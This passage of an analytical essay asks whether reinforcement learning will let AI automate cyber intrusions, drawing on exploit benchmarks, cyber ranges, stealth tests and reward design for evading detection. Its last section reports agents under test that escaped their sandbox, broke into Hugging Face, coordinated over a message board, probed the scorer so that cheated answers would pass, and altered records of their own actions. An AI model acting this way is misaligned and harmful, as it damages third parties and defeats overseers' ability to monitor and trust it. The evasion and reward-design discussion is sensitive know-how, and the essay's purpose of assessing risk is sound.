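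Cheng and colleagues found the fastest growth when they measured how much money models could steal in simulation from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Revenue doubled every 0.7 months among Anthropic's models from Opus 4.5 onwards, a rate that would multiply it about 145,000-fold in a year. This growth rate is a poor measure of skill, because the test used only 12 exploits and revenue depends heavily on how much money each contract held. Mythos Preview earned $35 million, $15 million more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit every contract.

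Counts of newly found vulnerabilities reflect spending as well as ability. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations recorded 142% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

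Xiaomi's 9-billion-parameter model allows a more direct comparison. Xiaomi applied RL separately in four fields, starting each time from the same imitation-trained version, and tested each resulting model on tasks like those it had trained on.

| Field | Verifier | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points | Share of the gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hacking (triggering bugs) | Fixed rules | 31.3 | 47.0 | 15.7 | 23% |
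| Programming | Automatic tests | 51.6 | 59.9 | 8.3 | 17% |
| Office work | Written criteria and a judge | 62.2 | 70.6 | 8.4 | 22% |
| Web design | Visual grading | 64.0 | 72.4 | 8.4 | 23% |

Hacking scores rose by almost twice as many points as scores in the other fields, but they also started lowest and had the most room to improve. RL closed a slightly larger share of the remaining gap in hacking than in programming, and the same share as in office work and web design. Hacking therefore stands out only when improvement is measured in points. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in difficulty and the training sets differ in size, with about 3,000 programming tasks and 1,000 hacking tasks.

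The results for office work and web design do not fit well with the argument that hacking suits reinforcement learning because success is easy to verify. Verifiers for office work and web design rely partly on judgement, which is slower and less consistent than checking a hacking task by matching an error type and a function name. If verifier quality were the main influence on how fast a model learns, hacking should have had a clear advantage over both.

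## Does the argument extend from exploits to whole intrusions?

The models that Xiaomi and Normann's team trained could fail thousands of times without consequences because they attacked private copies of their targets. An intruder in a company's live network can't fail that freely, so Heelan, whose QuickJS experiment is some of the best evidence that AI can write exploits, is much less sure that AI will soon automate intrusions.

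### Offline and online search

In offline search, an agent tries solutions on its own copy of the target, then uses one that works. Exploit development suits this well, since Heelan's agents could crash QuickJS as many times as needed. In online search, the agent must learn by acting on the live target. If it makes a wrong move, the defenders may notice, remove it and close the way it came in, which can end the whole operation. Heelan puts four tasks in this group, namely getting in, moving between machines, keeping access and copying data out. An attacker can do part of the work offline, for example by installing the same software as the target and developing an exploit against that copy. But the attacker can't copy a network whose layout, passwords and defences it hasn't seen.

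Suppose, using invented numbers, that an exploit works in 2% of attempts and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting defenders, who then end the attack. On a private copy, the agent can keep trying until it succeeds. On the live target, its chance of succeeding before the defenders notice is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 29%, however many tokens it has left. If RL raised the success rate to 20%, that chance would be 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 83%. Heelan's objection is therefore stronger against AI that searches by trial and error than against RL, provided that developers can train the skill somewhere.

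Heelan doesn't expect these tasks to stay out of reach. Heelan writes that if AI can automate programming and the running of production systems, it would be unusual for this kind of hacking to prove impossible. Heelan's objection is mainly that success at exploits is little evidence of when AI will be able to do these tasks.

In the first of two tests Heelan proposes, AI companies would use billions of tokens to attack hard, real targets such as Firefox or the Linux kernel, then publish how many tokens they used and how many working exploits they produced, even if they produced none. This would measure exploit development far better than tests on old bugs do, but it would not test online search.

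The second test is whether companies can sell AI agents that do the work of site reliability engineers, the staff who keep live systems running. Like an intruder, such an agent can't search freely, because a mistake such as deleting the production database would end the attempt. Success would be easier to see than in hacking, because the products would be public and successful hackers keep quiet. In January 2026 Heelan knew of no company that had fully automated the job. The comparison isn't exact, because a site reliability agent has permission, documentation and colleagues to ask, and nobody is trying to remove it.

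### Long attacks

Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If any mistake ends the attempt, the model finishes with probability 0.95³², or 19%. If it can retry each failed step once, it has a 99.75% chance of getting past each step and finishes 92% of the time. The length of an intrusion is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when mistakes are irreversible.

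The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, or simulated network, that it estimates would take a human 20 hours to complete. In April 2026 Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Small gains in reliability can produce sudden jumps in completion rates on long tasks. If the steps were independent and allowed no retries, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the completion rate from 30% to 60%.

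The software around a model matters too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that when the consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. However, a cheap harness, the program that connects a model to its tools, then closed the gap. Some failures on long attacks may therefore call for a better harness rather than more training.

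In *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026) raise a version of the length objection specific to language models, arguing that they lose track of events over hundreds of decisions and repeat actions that have failed. In their simulated company network, where five AI defenders worked together, language models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights could not sustain a multi-stage attack alone. The researchers had more success when a language model chose the strategy and a separate controller, trained with RL, chose each action.

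Much stronger models have since completed long attacks without such a controller, though not against active defenders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, the simulated network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI planted no route through the network, so the models had to find their own. They started without login details and had to take administrative control of the research systems.

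GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 78% would have a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate on this range is probably higher. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

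These results largely answer the objection about length, but several features made the range easier than a real company. A configuration error gave the models direct access to internal services, when they should have had to break into other machines first. AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud systems and no real users, although fewer systems meant fewer ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or a larger budget might improve them.

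The models solved Zero Energy through online search. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to failed experiments, so the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone was looking for them.

### Staying unnoticed

A failed exploit often crashes the program it attacks. The crash leaves a record and may interrupt a service staff rely on or set off software that watches for unusual behaviour. Even a successful attacker creates evidence by logging in at odd hours or copying unusual amounts of data. In The Last Ones, AISI didn't penalise a model for actions that would set off alerts, so a careful attack and a clumsy one could get the same score.

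*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes closer to separating stealth from other skills. For it, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real products, easy | 14 | 63 |
| Real products, medium | 15 | 30 |
| Real products, hard | 17 | 39 |
| Real products, elite | 0 | 0 |
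| Long, multi-stage attacks | 27 | 59 |
| Short tasks: attacking a network | 94 | 100 |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85 | 100 |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51 | 52 |

Evasion hardly changed, while the success rate on long attacks more than doubled. This fits the objection's prediction that a model would improve at tasks with a clear goal but not at avoiding detection. However, the evidence is thin, because there were only 22 short tasks across all three groups. Astra solved 20 of them at least once and never failed outside the evasion group, so both unsolved tasks must have been evasion tasks. Irregular also doesn't report how OpenAI trained either model, so evasion could have stayed flat because it is hard to train or because OpenAI didn't train for it.

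The tests on real products partly fulfil Heelan's first proposal. They used current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34. Irregular doesn't give the number of tokens used, which Heelan wanted to know, and its difficulty labels are predictions. Sol did slightly better on the challenges labelled hard than on those labelled easy, so the labels don't reliably show how difficult a challenge is for a model.

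Irregular found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", but AISI considers that Zero Energy supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for the Astra models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify for that rating by devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The two findings are compatible if "hardened" covers a wide range of protection. A well-configured network without a security team can be much easier to attack than the best-protected commercial products.

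Tests against active defenders are rarer. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set Opus 4.6 attackers against AI defenders on two ranges. The defenders had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attack began, and each session lasted about six hours in total. The attackers won all 10 sessions on a company network but none of the 10 on a military network, which each ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

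The defenders may not have caused those 10 results. In the team's earlier work, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 48 hours to fully take over a military range, compared with 4 hours for a company one. An attacker with five and a half hours would probably not have taken over the whole military network even without defenders. Balassone and colleagues reply that more time wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had stopped trying new approaches and were repeating the same scans. In either case, the results on the company network show that active AI defence doesn't always stop an AI attacker, even one much weaker than the Astra models.

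### Can "no alert" be a reward?

The argument from verifiable feedback extends to stealth if a developer can check for it automatically. A practice network can run the same detection software as a real company, and a verifier can check whether it raised any alerts. The developer might give an attempt 1 point if the agent reaches its goal without raising an alert and 0 otherwise. The reward has to include the goal because an agent that does nothing also raises no alerts.

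Requiring the agent to stay unnoticed makes a sparse reward sparser. If an agent reaches the goal in 10% of attempts and stays unnoticed in a tenth of those, only 1% of attempts earn a reward. A developer could instead give points for progress and subtract some for each alert. Shaikh and colleagues use something similar for their controller, which earns points for steps such as gaining access to a new machine, minus the defenders' score. Anything that raises the defenders' score therefore lowers the attacker's reward, without anyone having to define stealth.

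A harder problem is that an alert doesn't reliably indicate whether anyone will respond. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran human-led practice attacks on two organisations at once, using the same playbook. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that one security team took affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones, and nobody responded.

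A model that learned to avoid every alert would be needlessly cautious at the second organisation, while one that learned the blind spots of a single detection program might still fail at the first, where people were watching. CISA's attackers took over the main Windows network at both organisations, so the simplest form of Heelan's argument is wrong to assume that detection always ends an operation.

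The reward also gives an agent a reason to attack the detector. An agent that switches the detector off or deletes its records triggers no alerts. A real attacker might do the same, so the developer has to decide whether this counts as reward hacking or as part of the skill being trained. In a real company, a detector that suddenly stops reporting can itself attract attention, and the practice network would have to reproduce that.

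### What practice networks leave out

Researchers who train AI to defend networks have more experience of this difficulty than those who train it to attack them. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments. It describes a "sim-to-real" gap, where an agent does well in a simulator but badly on a real network, partly because it may learn quirks of the simulator that don't exist elsewhere.

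Their paper concerns defenders, but most of the missing features matter to attackers as well:

- People: simulated users often follow simple scripts. Real users create varied traffic that can hide an attacker, and sometimes report something odd.
- Opponents: a fixed opponent teaches an agent to beat that opponent. A small change in its behaviour can make the agent fail.
- Timing: many simulators make attackers, defenders and users take turns. On a real network they all act at once, and some actions take seconds while others take hours.
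- Information: a simulator may tell an agent directly whether a machine is compromised. A real defender has to infer this from logs, and a real attacker has to infer whether anyone has noticed.
- Endings: a training attempt ends and the network resets. Real intruders may wait months or years before acting, so training on short attempts favours quick wins.

Language-model agents avoid part of this gap because they can type ordinary commands into real software on virtual machines, as the small model did in Normann's experiment. A developer therefore doesn't need to invent a simplified list of actions. Hicks and colleagues think existing tools can make realistic copies of machines and networks. They also recommend training attackers and defenders against each other, so that neither faces a fixed opponent. In one British government programme, researchers had some success moving a defending agent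 from a simulator to a real system, though it took considerable engineering. People's behaviour and long periods of time are still much harder to reproduce than software.

Training on realistic intrusions is also expensive. Each of Xiaomi's training steps for MiMo-V2.6 included roughly 1,000 hacking attempts. At $168 each, 1,000 attempts at Zero Energy would cost $168,000 per step, and a step would take more than 15 hours even if all the attempts ran in parallel. A leading AI company could afford some training at that price, especially since it pays less for computing than it charges customers, but it would get far fewer attempts for its money than from bug-triggering tasks. It would also need many different networks, and AISI spent five months building Zero Energy.

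### What happened in a real break-in

A live target gives an attacker noisier feedback than a practice machine does. If a stolen password stops working, it may have expired, or the defenders may have discovered the theft and cancelled it. There is little public evidence on how well AI handles this ambiguity. Heelan cites Anthropic's report that a Chinese hacking team used the company's models to orchestrate attacks, but concludes only that organisations are trying to make this work.

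The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is much better documented, and nobody ordered it. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, the set of exploitation tasks, with some safeguards off. On 8 July, agents escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They gained administrative access to several groups of machines within 13 hours of first running code on one part of those systems.

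The agents were not especially stealthy. OpenAI's monitoring had flagged earlier activity on 27 June, but staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that it didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, another alert led staff to shut down a compromised internal service, and the tests resumed two days later. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a concerned customer. It connected its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, after a new alert.

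This is a real case of successful online search, and it differs from the one Heelan describes. An outside review by the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Many of their attempts failed, but one agent's failure did not stop the others, and a discovery by one soon reached hundreds. An attacker with many agents can therefore survive mistakes that would end a single agent's search, as long as the defenders don't shut out all the agents at once.

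The agents also had an advantage that most intruders lack, because some of their early activity took place inside OpenAI, where staff could mistake it for an ordinary test. A bank would have no such innocent explanation for the same activity on its network.

The outside reviewers found that the agents could already produce the answers to their tasks before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected that it might reject answers obtained by cheating. Many also worked on altering the records of their own actions. They were trying to hide from a verifier rather than a security team, but they still treated concealment as part of the task. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, and unintended messages between agents rose sharply during training. So at least some of the behaviour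 that made this intrusion possible can increase during training even when intrusion isn't rewarded.
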